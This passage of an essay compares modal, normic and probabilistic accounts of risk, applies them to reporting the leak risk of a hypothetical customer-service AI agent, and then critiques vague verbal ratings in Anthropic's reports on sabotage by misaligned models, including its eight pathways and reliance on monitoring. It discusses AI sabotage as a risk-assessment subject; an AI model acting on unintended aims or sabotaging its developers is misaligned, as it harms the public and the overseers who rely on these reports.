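Ebert and colleagues presented the two plots to 105 people in the United Kingdom, after excluding one participant with a background in philosophy. Participants imagined living in the affected area and said which plot they would prefer and whether one bomb was more likely to go off, in the sense of a higher "risk of the bomb detonating". The percentages and significance tests in the paper imply the following counts.

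| | Judged the risks equal | Judged the lottery bomb riskier | Judged the other bomb riskier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the lottery bomb | 8 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| Preferred the other bomb | 21 | 33 | 1 | 55 |
| Had no preference | 32 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 61 | 34 | 10 | 105 |

Pritchard's preference was the most common, but a majority (58%) judged the risks equal, as the probabilistic account predicts. Twenty-one people preferred the second bomb while judging the risks equal, so a preference does not always reflect a judgement of risk. They may have disliked waiting for a lottery draw.

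The survey was small and its scenarios were outlandish, so it can't settle what "risk" means, but it is relevant to anyone who publishes a probability. About a third of the participants judged the lottery bomb riskier even though they knew the odds. Some readers of the company's report may likewise see "one in a million" and still ask how easily a leak could happen.

### A bomb with longer odds

Ebert and colleagues then use Pritchard's method to argue against the modal account. In their third plot, the bomb explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The odds are about a billion to one, so this bomb is roughly 80 times less likely to go off than the first. But both explosions require only that six balls fall in a certain way, so the two bombs are equally risky on the modal account. They are also equally risky on the normic account, because neither set of numbers would need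 a special explanation if it came up.

| Trigger | Probability | Modal and normic accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Six numbers between 1 and 49 | 1 in 14 million | Higher risk |
| Three far-fetched events | 1 in 14 million (stipulated) | Lower risk |
| Six numbers between 1 and 99 | About 1 in a billion | Same risk as the first bomb |

The problem for the modal account gets worse if the draw has fewer balls. The chance of drawing five particular numbers between 1 and 99 is about 1 in 72 million, a fifth of the chance for the first bomb. But only five balls have to match instead of six, so on the modal account, this bomb would arguably have to count as riskier.

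The customer agent could face the same problem. Suppose it accepts an order number as proof of identity, and a fraudster guesses numbers at random. If the company adds two random digits to every order number, each guess is 100 times less likely to succeed. But the fraudster would still only have to type different digits to guess correctly, so the closest world with a leak is about as close as before. If the company reported only modal closeness, its stated risk level would barely change.

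### The asbestos objection

Ebert and colleagues consider another problem more serious. Someone is about to drill into the wall of a house built in Western Australia in the 1970s and wonders about the risk that the wall contains asbestos. The objection goes as follows:

1. On the modal account, this risk depends on how close the closest world is in which the wall contains asbestos.
2. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.
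3. If the wall does contain asbestos, the closest such world is the actual one, and the risk is as high as it can be.
4. If the risk is low, it follows that the wall contains no asbestos.
5. So the owner can't judge that the risk is low without taking a view on whether there is asbestos in the wall, which is exactly what she doesn't know.

O'Sullivan and Mace add a neighbour who has the same evidence and is about to drill into a similar wall. Only the first wall contains asbestos, so the modal account assigns a higher risk to drilling into it, although both owners ought to take the same precautions.

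On the modal account, calling a risk "low" in a report would mean predicting that the event won't happen. If the company wrote that the risk of a leak in the coming year was low, a single leak that year would make the statement false, however well the company had supported it. On the probabilistic account, the statement could still have been true, because improbable things sometimes happen. The customer agent is expected to leak about twice a year, so on the modal account the company could hardly ever call the yearly risk low.

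### Actual risk and assessed risk

Pritchard replied in 2022 that the objection confuses two things. Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, summarises the reply as distinguishing the actual risk from the assessment that is appropriate given someone's limited information. The actual risk depends on the facts about the wall. An owner with a clean inspection report can reasonably judge the risk to be low, even if the inspector missed the asbestos and the judgement is false. O'Sullivan and Mace report that Pritchard sees nothing odd in this, because people can make reasonable mistakes about any objective feature of the world.

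Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, answered in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023). Suppose a friend advises the owner to drill if the risk of asbestos is low. On the modal account, this means "drill if the wall contains no asbestos in any close world", and the close worlds include the actual one. If the owner can't reasonably judge that her wall is free of asbestos, she can't reasonably judge that the risk is low either. If she can, she has no reason to care about the other worlds. Smith compares this to advising her to drill as long as no wall in the neighbourhood contains asbestos, which is correct advice that she either can't follow or doesn't need.

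This seems to me a decisive reply if "low risk" is supposed to guide a decision on its own.

It weakens a conditional statement less. The company can know that a leak will happen only if its identity check fails, even if it doesn't know whether the check will fail.

In the rejoinder, Smith also asks whether risk is objective. In one example, two people bet on heads and a fair coin lands heads. One has seen the result and says there is no risk of tails, while the other hasn't looked and says the risk is high. Smith thinks both can be right, each relative to their own evidence. But if the coin had two heads, the second person would in a sense be wrong, so facts beyond the speaker's evidence sometimes matter too.

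The company's figure of one leak in a million conversations also depends on what the report's author knew. It can be correct given that knowledge, even if an engineer who has just learned that the identity check is off correctly puts the rate at one in 1,000.

### A defence of maximal risk

Grossi accepts that everything true is at maximal modal risk and argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If you get shot, you were not safe from being shot. Being at risk is the opposite of being safe, so you were at risk. Anyone who rejects this consequence for risk would also have to reject it for safety.

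Grossi's second argument uses a case in which John wonders whether nuclear waste is buried in his garden. It is, and the radiation kills anyone who lives in the house for more than a month, as John already has. John is clearly at high risk of dying from radiation poisoning. Grossi thinks it would be very odd to add that the risk of there being waste in the garden is low.

Hirvelä, in *Metaphysics of risk and luck*, gives an example that counts against the modal account. Yen buys 999,999 of the million tickets in a lottery, and Triss buys the last one and wins. The modal account implies that Yen was at greater risk of losing than Triss, and that buying more tickets did not reduce Yen's risk. Grossi replies by supposing that Yen mortgaged her house to pay for the tickets. Given that Triss holds the winning ticket, Yen is at very high risk of losing her home, and losing the lottery is the only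 reason she would lose it.

Grossi's examples show that people sometimes use "at risk" to describe how things really stand, regardless of what anyone knows. But the examples depend on telling the reader where the waste is and who holds the winning ticket. A bank deciding before the draw whether to lend Yen the money would be right to put her chance of losing at one in a million. Like the bank, an evaluator reporting on an AI system has to judge the risk without knowing the outcome. Grossi doesn't claim otherwise, and regards both the modal and probabilistic notions of risk as legitimate.

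### Risk as the need for an explanation

The normic account keeps Pritchard's verdict on the first two bombs but avoids the asbestos objection. If the lights in your house flicker and you say "that's not normal", you mean that there must be some reason for it, such as faulty wiring, and not only that it rarely happens. Any particular set of lottery numbers is very rare, but nobody would look for a special reason why it came up, whereas a horse winning the Grand National by two kilometres would need a lot of explaining.

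Abnormal things happen, so an event can occur even though its normic risk was low. If an inspector found no asbestos in a wall, its presence would need an explanation, such as a mix-up of samples. The owner can therefore correctly call the risk low even if the wall turns out to contain asbestos.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) argue in *A unified theory of risk* that the normic account has a problem similar to the modal account's. When someone flips a fair coin, heads and tails would both be perfectly normal, so the normic account puts each at maximal risk. It puts "heads or tails" at maximal risk too, although that outcome is certain and heads is not. Hirvelä and Paterson call this the *privileged world problem* because what happens in a single world can be enough to make an event maximally risky. That world is the actual one in the modal account and any of the most normal ones in the normic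 account. Smith (2026) responds in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a different interpretation of the normic account, and of "maximal risk" in particular, avoids their criticisms to some extent.

Hirvelä and Paterson's other counterexample is dry spaghetti. If you bend a strand from both ends, it nearly always breaks into three or more pieces, whereas pens and sticks break into two. After breaking enough strands, you know what the next one will do, but Hirvelä and Paterson think a break into three pieces still calls for an explanation, so the normic account implies that the risk of it is low. A defender could say that after a hundred strands the surprising result would be a clean break in two. That reply is plausible, but it makes normality depend heavily on frequency, and the account was supposed to keep the two separate.

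*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* raises a more practical difficulty with the normality account. To rank events by normality, an assessor must first rank how special their explanations would be, and supporters of the account don't say how to do this. The paper also points out that abnormal events may need no special explanation in an abnormal situation.

Language models are an awkward case for the same reason. Their behaviour often surprises the people who build them, so the fact that an event would need explaining is weak evidence that it won't happen. Suppose that the customer agent gave out addresses whenever a customer asked for them in rhyme. Engineers would have called this abnormal before they discovered it, and they would certainly want an explanation, yet it could happen every time somebody tried it.

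### Counting worlds as well as measuring their distance

Hirvelä and Paterson think that each of the older accounts looks at only one thing. In their *unified theory*, the risk of an event depends both on how close the worlds are in which it occurs and on what proportion of worlds those are. Each world *w* gets a similarity value *s*(*w*), which is 1 for the actual world and smaller for worlds that resemble it less. The risk score of an event *E* is

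*R*(*E*) = (sum of *s*(*w*) over the worlds where *E* occurs) / (sum of *s*(*w*) over all worlds)

One of their examples has five worlds with similarity values of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. The formula gives these scores:

| Where the event occurs | Calculation | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Only in one of the 0.7 worlds | 0.7 / 3 | 0.23 |
| Only in the 0.1 world | 0.1 / 3 | 0.03 |
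| In both of the 0.7 worlds | 1.4 / 3 | 0.47 |
| Only in the actual world | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
| In all five worlds | 3 / 3 | 1 |

The first two events each occur in one world out of five, but the closer one has seven times the score, which matches Pritchard's judgement about the first two bombs. A bomb with longer odds gets a lower score because it explodes in a smaller share of worlds. An event that actually occurs no longer automatically gets the maximum score. The scores show how much riskier one event is than another, whereas the modal and normic accounts only rank events.

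The theory does not completely remove the asbestos problem. If the wall contains asbestos, the large value of the actual world counts towards the score, so the owner still can't calculate the score without knowing what is in the wall. Hirvelä and Paterson accept that people with poor evidence have to estimate. They also accept that if the three far-fetched events were really going to happen, the second bomb would be riskier.

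The scores obey the axioms of probability, so the unified theory may be just the probabilistic account with unusual starting values. Hirvelä and Paterson reply that ordinary probability theory allows distributions that their theory forbids, because it always gives closer worlds more weight. Smith (2026) concludes that the unified theory is very similar to the probabilistic account and may share its shortcomings.

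The formula somewhat supports Smith, since it only weights the worlds and divides by the total. For a report, a bigger problem is that nobody has a procedure for deciding whether to weight a world 0.7 or 0.4. Even if the company had one, a reader could not tell from a score of 0.23 whether leaks were fairly common or merely easy to bring about.

### Different accounts for different decisions

Ebert and colleagues think the probabilistic and normic accounts both capture part of the ordinary idea of risk, and they reject the modal account. O'Sullivan and Mace accept all three and try to say when each applies.

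O'Sullivan and Mace recommend the normic account for one person making one decision. In their marathon example, the woman has no sign of heart trouble, so she can see without statistics that her death would need a special explanation and that the risk is therefore low. If one of her parents has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition, she has a 50% chance of having it too, and her death would be less hard to explain. They put the chance of death at 0.05% for a runner with the condition, against 0.001% for runners in general. They call 0.05% still reasonably low, but think the normic account is a better guide for her because it rates the risk as fairly high.

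Their figures suggest that probability would guide her quite well too. With a 50% chance of having the condition, her chance of death is about 0.025%, which is 25 times the general figure. She would learn that her risk is higher and by how much.

For decisions about many people, O'Sullivan and Mace switch to probability. If a city council plans a marathon for 10,000 runners, there is about a 10% chance that one of them will die of cardiac arrest. Each death would be abnormal, and on the normic account the risk that somebody dies is no higher than the risk for any single runner. The council should ignore this normic result and consider buying defibrillators. O'Sullivan and Mace reserve the modal account for cases in which nobody has any evidence, such as an undetected asteroid heading for Earth.

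A company with 2 million conversations a year is in the council's position, so on this view its report should give probabilities. A customer deciding whether to use the agent is more like the runner. But O'Sullivan and Mace object to probability mainly because ordinary people lack the data and the mathematics to calculate it, which matters less when the company can calculate it and publish the result.

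Hirvelä and Paterson object that pluralists need to say which notion of risk to use for a given event, and that they need a way to calculate with risks of different kinds. O'Sullivan and Mace offer an answer to the first objection. A report can easily avoid the second by stating a probability and a degree of closeness separately.

### Closeness as a guide to decisions

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that the modal and normic accounts don't belong in a theory of how people should make decisions. The company needs to know about leaks to estimate the probability of one, but to say how close or how normal a leak is, it also has to compare the leak with other possibilities. Most decision-makers don't know enough to do that.

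The manuscript's main argument starts with two possible events that are equally probable and equally bad, but one is much further from the actual world. On the modal account, the distant event is the smaller risk. This ranking does no harm here, because the choice between the events makes no difference. But suppose the distant event is slightly worse. If the extra distance outweighs the extra harm, that event still counts as the smaller risk, and people who follow the account will make the world worse over time.

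The customer company could lose money this way. Suppose its agent can leak data through either of two faults, each with a probability of one in a million per conversation. The first fault needs one ordinary slip, and each leak costs $80,000. The second needs a string of far-fetched events, and each leak costs $90,000. Over a year, the first costs $160,000 on average and the second $180,000. If the company can repair only one and chooses the first because it is closer, it will lose an average of $20,000 a year more than if it had repaired the second.

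The argument assumes that average loss is the right way to judge such choices. That assumption is open to question for a single catastrophe, but it is hard to dispute for losses that recur every year. Yang (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that the modal approach to reducing risk is either unnecessary or trivial, depending on how probable the event is.

Smith offers a partial answer on behalf of the normic account in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Under this theory, people use normality only to decide which possibilities they may ignore, then weigh the rest by probability and value in the usual way. This is more sensible than ranking every risk by normality, but it suits a person with one decision better than a company with 2 million conversations. Across that many conversations, something that would need a special explanation each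 time could still happen every month.

### One safeguard or two

These arguments count against replacing probability with closeness, but they don't show that closeness is useless to a reader who already has the probability. Hirvelä rejects the modal account but lists its advice on managing risk among its attractions. The advice is to take measures that push unwanted possibilities further away, and an extra safeguard is a natural example.

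Suppose that in one conversation out of 1,000, the customer agent would send an address to the wrong person if nothing stopped it. The company considers two designs. The first has only a strict identity check, which misses one wrong request in 1,000. The second has a looser identity check that misses one in 40, followed by a filter that scans outgoing messages and misses one in 25. If the check and the filter fail independently, together they also miss one in 1,000.

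| | One safeguard | Two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per conversation | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected leaks a year | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards that have to fail | 1 | 2 |
| Expected leaks a year without the identity check | 2,000 | 80 |
| Expected leaks a year without the filter | No filter | 50 |

The two designs are equally risky on the probabilistic account, but on the modal account the second is plausibly less risky in any conversation that doesn't end in a leak, because more would have to change for a leak to occur. This difference applies only to single conversations, since both designs will probably leak at least once over a year.

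On the normic account, the risk of a leak is low if the leak would need a special explanation. If two customers have the same name and live on the same street, a mix-up between them would need no special explanation, even if it is rare. But if the filter let through an address it had blocked a thousand times before, engineers would look for a fault. The company can apply this account by listing the kinds of leak it already knows how to explain, since it could have prevented those.

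The number of safeguards is only a rough guide to closeness. A filter that misses one message in 25 fails so often that its failure is hardly a distant possibility, and two weak safeguards may keep a leak no further away than one good one. The safeguards also have to be independent. Suppose both rely on the same customer database, and a wrong entry in it defeats both in one dangerous request out of 100. The agent would then leak at least 20 addresses a year instead of two, and a single error could cause each of those leaks.

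The last two rows of the table give the expected number of leaks when a safeguard is missing, which is a conditional probability multiplied by the number of conversations. The probabilistic account can therefore cover these cases. This fits Yang's view that the modal approach may be unnecessary. But a company that reports only its overall rate has no reason to calculate those rows, whereas one that asks what would have to change for a leak to occur has to examine each safeguard.

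### What to write instead of "low"

A claim about probability needs a rate and the evidence for it. The strict identity check would miss about three of 3,000 test requests from the wrong person, and a count that small is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 6 leaks a year. In tests of the same size, the looser check would miss about 75 requests and the filter about 120. The range for the second design is therefore narrower, at about 1.5 to 2.7 leaks a year, but only if the company has also tested whether the two safeguards fail together.

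Closeness needs a description of what would have to go wrong. For the design with one safeguard, the company could write:

> We estimate one leak per million conversations, or about two a year. About one conversation in 1,000 includes a request from the wrong person, and in tests the identity check missed 3 of 3,000 such requests. If the check fails, nothing else prevents a leak.

For the design with two, the last sentence would change:

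> A leak occurs only if both the identity check and the message filter fail. We looked for single faults that would disable both and found none.

Neither version uses the word "low". If the company wants to keep the word, it should apply it to the probability, as in "a low probability of a leak in any one conversation", because most people in the survey judged risk that way. It should describe the safeguards separately. Otherwise the company could choose the meaning afterwards, as it could with an unnamed event. It could say it had meant the number of safeguards if there were too many leaks, or the leak rate if its only safeguard failed.

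Calling the risk "low" can also hide a change. Suppose the company replaces the two safeguards with the strict identity check to save money and reports that the risk of a leak is "still low". The leak rate is the same, but if a faulty update switches off the identity check for one day, the company should expect five or six leaks that day. With the old design, it would probably have had none.

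## Combining several events into one overall rating

The company can now state the risk of a leak properly, but its managers and most of its customers would still like a single rating for the whole agent. The company could check that the risk of each unwanted event is low and conclude that the agent is low-risk. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the individual ratings measure.

### Checklist reasoning

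Ebert and colleagues call this *checklist reasoning*. In their example, you are worried about being late for a meeting, and a friend reassures you. You have left enough time, so only a breakdown or a serious traffic jam could make you late. The car is fairly new and the roads are quiet, so the risk of each is low. Your friend concludes that the risk of being late is low too. The reasoning has this form:

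1. The risk of A is low.
2. The risk of B is low.
3. So the risk of "A or B" is low.

On the modal account, this is valid. Every possible world in which "A or B" occurs is a world in which A occurs or a world in which B occurs. The closest world with "A or B" is therefore the closest world with A or the closest world with B, whichever is closer. It follows that

risk(A or B) = the higher of risk(A) and risk(B)

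If both risks are low, the higher one is low as well. The proof for the normic account is the same, with "most normal" instead of "closest".

On the probabilistic account, the reasoning is invalid, because

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B can't both happen, the last term is zero and the probabilities add. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 5 and a 1/6 chance of landing on 6, so it has a 1/3 chance of landing on one or the other. If "low" means at most 20%, the risk of a 5 and the risk of a 6 are each low, but the risk of rolling a 5 or a 6 is not.

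On any account, the conclusion also fails if the list leaves something out, such as a closed bridge on your way to work.

### Eight events at 1% each

Suppose a report lists eight events, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one of them happens depends on how they are related.

| Relation between the events | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| They only ever happen together | 1% |
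| They are independent | 7.7% |
| No two of them can happen in the same year | 8% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99⁸. An assessor who knows nothing about how the events are related can still report 8% as an upper limit, because the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To guarantee an overall chance of at most 1%, the assessor would have to show that each event has a chance of at most 0.125%.

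The expected number of events is 0.08 a year in all three rows.

On the modal and normic accounts, the eight events together are only as risky as the riskiest one. Adding more events at the same level would leave the overall rating unchanged. A company could therefore keep adding functions to its agent, each with its own small risk, and never have to raise the rating.

### Risks too small to bother with

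Ebert and colleagues point to two established practices that seem to rely on checklist reasoning. One is *de minimis* risk management, which the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to use explicitly, in the 1960s. Regulators still use it widely for health and environmental risks. They set a low threshold, disregard every possibility below it and analyse the rest in detail. If a breakdown and a traffic jam both fall below your threshold, you take no precautions against being late, even though the risk of being late may be above it. Ebert and colleagues doubt the approach is coherent unless checklist reasoning is valid. They suspect the same problem in some scoring systems, which give a risk factor zero points when the risk is low enough.

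The customer company could exploit such a threshold. Its agent grants a wrong refund in one conversation out of 500. Suppose the company ignores every risk below 1 in 5,000. Wrong refunds are above that threshold, but if the company lists them separately for 20 product categories with equal shares, each category has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and falls below it. The company would then ignore all 4,000 wrong refunds a year without changing the agent. A threshold for single events therefore needs a limit on the total risk that the assessor ignores.

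The other practice is proof in criminal trials. In many jurisdictions, the prosecution in a theft case has to prove that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it for good and did not have the owner's permission. Courts apply the standard of reasonable doubt to each element separately, but the defendant is innocent if any of them is false. Suppose the evidence leaves a 5% chance that each element is false. If these chances are independent, the defendant has a 14% chance of being innocent (1 − 0.95³). A court might well convict in this case but acquit if it had a 14% doubt about a single element.

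Ebert and colleagues take these practices as a reason to consider other notions of risk, but they accept that the practices may need reform. The theft example suggests they do need it, because someone facing prison has good reason to care about the total doubt, however the law divides it up.

Hirvelä and Paterson object that if small risks never add up, large ones never do either, since the proof works for any level of risk. In their example, Jani has to buy you a Big Mac if you roll a 6, and Leinonen has to buy you one if you roll a 5 or a 6. Leinonen is plainly at greater risk of losing, but on the modal and normic accounts the two bets are equally risky.

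Hirvelä and Paterson explain *de minimis* thresholds as a matter of convenience. A law firm deciding whether to accept a client may look at only some of the known risks, because looking at all of them would take too long. It can enter the others as zero in later calculations and accept a slightly worse assessment. This is a sensible explanation of why people ignore small risks, but it doesn't limit how many they may ignore. In Hirvelä and Paterson's own model, two events with low scores of 0.2 and 0.1 have a combined score of 0.3, which is no longer low, but if the assessor enters both as zero, the combined score is zero. The company with 20 product categories could enter 20 low scores as zero in the same way.

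Checklist reasoning may still be good enough for one person's decision, but a company that expects thousands of events a year has to add.

### Which event Anthropic rates

Since October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic has published overall ratings that specify the events they cover, which makes them far more informative than "Claude is low-risk". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the model Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". The rating covers misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, where "misaligned" roughly means that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 gives a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost the same rating for almost the same event. It explicitly excludes threats in which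 people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

The wording still varies within the February document, and the variants describe different events:

- In the definition of sabotage, the model acts in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes.
- In the introduction, the model's actions contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes.
- In the overall assessment, catastrophic outcomes occur that the model's misaligned actions substantially enabled.

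A model could raise the risk of a catastrophe that never happens. This would count as sabotage under the definition, but the event in the overall assessment would not have occurred.

The difference can be large. A footnote in Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the effect in question. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such sabotage is 1% and that a catastrophe otherwise has a 10% chance. Sabotage would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 15%, so it adds 1% × 5% = 0.05% to the overall chance. "Very low" might refer to the 1% or to the 0.05%, which differ by a factor of 20.

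### Levels without numbers or periods

The summary of the February *Risk Report* rates four threats in words, with no probabilities beside them.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

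Only two of the three "very low" ratings add "but not negligible", so a reader might infer that the third risk, from automated research, is negligible, which Anthropic may not have meant.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's claim that the models pose no "significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also undefined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had only had the evidence in the original February report. Later evidence persuaded METR to agree. Readers can't tell how large the disagreement would have been, because neither "very low" nor the rating METR would have preferred comes with a number.

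The period each rating covers is also unclear. Bowman and colleagues describe the risks as they stood in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic's August 2026 report covers developments up to 15 July. Readers can learn from these dates how recent the evidence is, but not whether "very low" refers to the next six months or to the whole time the models remain in use. Anthropic plans to publish a new report every three to six months, so readers could reasonably assume that each rating applies until the next report. A risk of 0.5% every six months would come to about 5% over five years.

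Anthropic does address how risk adds up across developers. It distinguishes the *marginal* risk, which its own systems add to the risk from other developers, from the *absolute* risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It considers the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 very low in both senses. With five similar developers, the absolute risk could be almost five times the marginal risk, so "very low" may have to cover a fairly wide range.

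In the February summary, Anthropic writes that risks are low for each of the four threats and, with this in mind, concludes that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society. That test requires the combined risk from all four threats. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance to weigh against the benefits could be as high as 4%. Using the combined risk might not change the conclusion, but Anthropic counts the benefits from the company as a whole, so it should count the risks the same way.

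### Eight pathways and one rating

For sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic examines eight pathways that could lead to a catastrophe. It considers them representative enough that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance overall. This resembles checklist reasoning, but in the summary table Anthropic grades the reasons for thinking each pathway is unlikely to end in catastrophe, not the risk level of each pathway. It grades the model's lack of inclination to act this way as a strong reason for three pathways and a moderate one for five, and monitoring as a moderate reason for five and a weak one for three. For one pathway, the table lists only one moderate reason and one weak one.

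Nobody can add up such grades. If each pathway had a 1% chance, the total could be anything from 1% to 8%, and Anthropic's argument doesn't establish where in that range it would lie. Bowman and colleagues had earlier described several threats with "similar but low" levels of risk. Adding matters most in that case, because if one threat were much larger than the others, the total would be close to the risk from that threat alone.

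Anthropic could reply that the pathways are far from independent. It acknowledges that most of them depend on the same findings about the model's training, behaviour and abilities, and on the same safeguards. If the pathways would mostly occur together, the chance of at least one occurring is closer to 1% than to 8%. But the overlap also weakens the evidence, because one mistaken finding could undermine the case that several pathways are unlikely.

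The August 2026 report has a better structure. Anthropic divides the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour into harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. The second part is similar to Kaplan and Garrick's row for "everything else". Expected harms can be added, provided that no harm is counted in more than one part.

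Verbal ratings are harder to add than numbers. Suppose "low" covers anything from 0.1 to 1 on some scale of expected harm. Three events rated "low" could total 0.6 if each is 0.2, which is still low, or 1.5 if each is 0.5, which is above the low range.

A rating is even less clear when it comes from multiplying words such as "high" and "low". Anthropic further divides the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment and treats each part as the product of three factors: how probable the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to get past the safeguards. For types that Anthropic has already observed, the factors are roughly "high", "low" and "low". If "high" means 100% and "low" means 10% (for harm, 10% of the worst case), the product is 1%, but if "low" means 1%, the product is 0.01%. Two readers who disagree by a factor of 10 about "low" would therefore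 disagree by a factor of 100 about the product.

### The difference between "low" and "very low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but acknowledges that the evidence could still support "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focuses on this change. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. (A *system card* is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety.)

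Uncertainty alone can raise a probability. Suppose an assessor sees a 99% chance that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 5%. The overall probability is about 0.15%. If new incidents lead the assessor to raise the chance of the 5% figure from 1% to 10%, the overall probability rises to 0.59%, although 0.1% is still the most plausible figure. Anthropic could therefore be right to raise the rating. But in February it had mentioned "substantial uncertainty" about new weapons alongside the level. Readers need to know if a level already includes the uncertainty or if they should allow for it themselves.

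The definition of the event also changed. In February, the event was sabotage that raised the risk of "catastrophic" outcomes. Anthropic changed this to "harmful" outcomes in its April update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, and to "significantly harmful" ones in August. A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it contains, so broadening the definition can raise the rating. That is probably not the main reason for the rise here, since Anthropic's explanation in the Fable 5.1 card still concerns catastrophic harm.

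The sequence of ratings for this type of risk looks like this:

| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Low (in the summary) |
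| 25 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low (corrected) |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models up to 15 July | Low |

The April rating shows that "very low" is wide enough for the risk to rise noticeably without a change of label.

The two June entries come from the same document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its summary originally described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section had "very low". Anyone who read only the summary was unlikely to notice the error, because either rating fit the sentence. On 11 June, Anthropic published corrections to errors such as mislabelled charts and inconsistent spelling, but it did not correct the rating until 25 June. Seven weeks later, the opposite change, from "very low" to "low", was newsworthy.

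The original June summary may have been imprecise rather than false. When Anthropic wrote in February that risks were "low for each" threat, three of the four ratings were "very low", so "low" must have included "very low". The correction matters only if "low" excludes "very low", which must also be true for the August change to be a change.

Other readers have run into the same ambiguity. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low" in August, although the February table had "very low". Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that it "continue[s]" to assess this risk as low. A reader can't tell from "continue" whether the rating changed at some point or "low" again includes "very low".

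A developer may also base one model's rating on another's. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. This saves work and is reasonable for similar models. But if Anthropic later revises Fable 5's rating, it has to revisit every rating based on that one.

### How people read words for probability

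Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, discovered in 1951 how differently people can interpret such words. His office had reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

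People can misread probability terms even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports how members of the public in 24 countries interpreted the IPCC's terms. They understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers matched the scale better when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

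Patients make a similar mistake with medicines. European guidelines define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked people who took statins, a type of cholesterol drug, how likely they were to get certain side effects. Those who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put their chance at 18% on average, while those who read a number put it at 2%. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who read the word did so by much more.

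The scales also disagree with one another.

| Scale | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| IPCC | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| European medicine leaflets | Rare | 0.01–0.1% |
| European medicine leaflets | Very rare | Below 0.01% |

A 9% chance of a catastrophe would be "very unlikely" on the first two scales. To be "very rare" on the scale for medicines, the chance would have to be more than 900 times smaller. Someone who reads that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low" could have either meaning in mind.

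Authors who worry about false precision can give a wide band, such as "between 0.01% and 1% a year". An assessor who can decide between "low" and "very low" must have some idea of where the boundary lies, and can write it down. Writing "very low (below 0.1% a year)" each time would also have made the June error easier to catch, because the mistaken "low" would have appeared beside a number that didn't match it.

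### A form for an overall rating

The customer company could add up everything on its list, but the result would be nearly useless. The chance of a wrong refund, a leak or an injury is at most 0.2006% per conversation, and wrong refunds account for almost all of it. If the number of leaks doubled, the total would rise to 0.2007%. It makes more sense to combine events that readers would take about equally seriously. The company could group leaks and injuries as "serious events" and report refunds separately. (Some readers will think an injury much worse than a leak, so the form should also show each event on its own.)

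| Item | Entry for the customer agent |
|---|---|
| Events covered | The agent sends a customer's address, phone number or payment details to the wrong person; the agent gives advice that leads to an injury |
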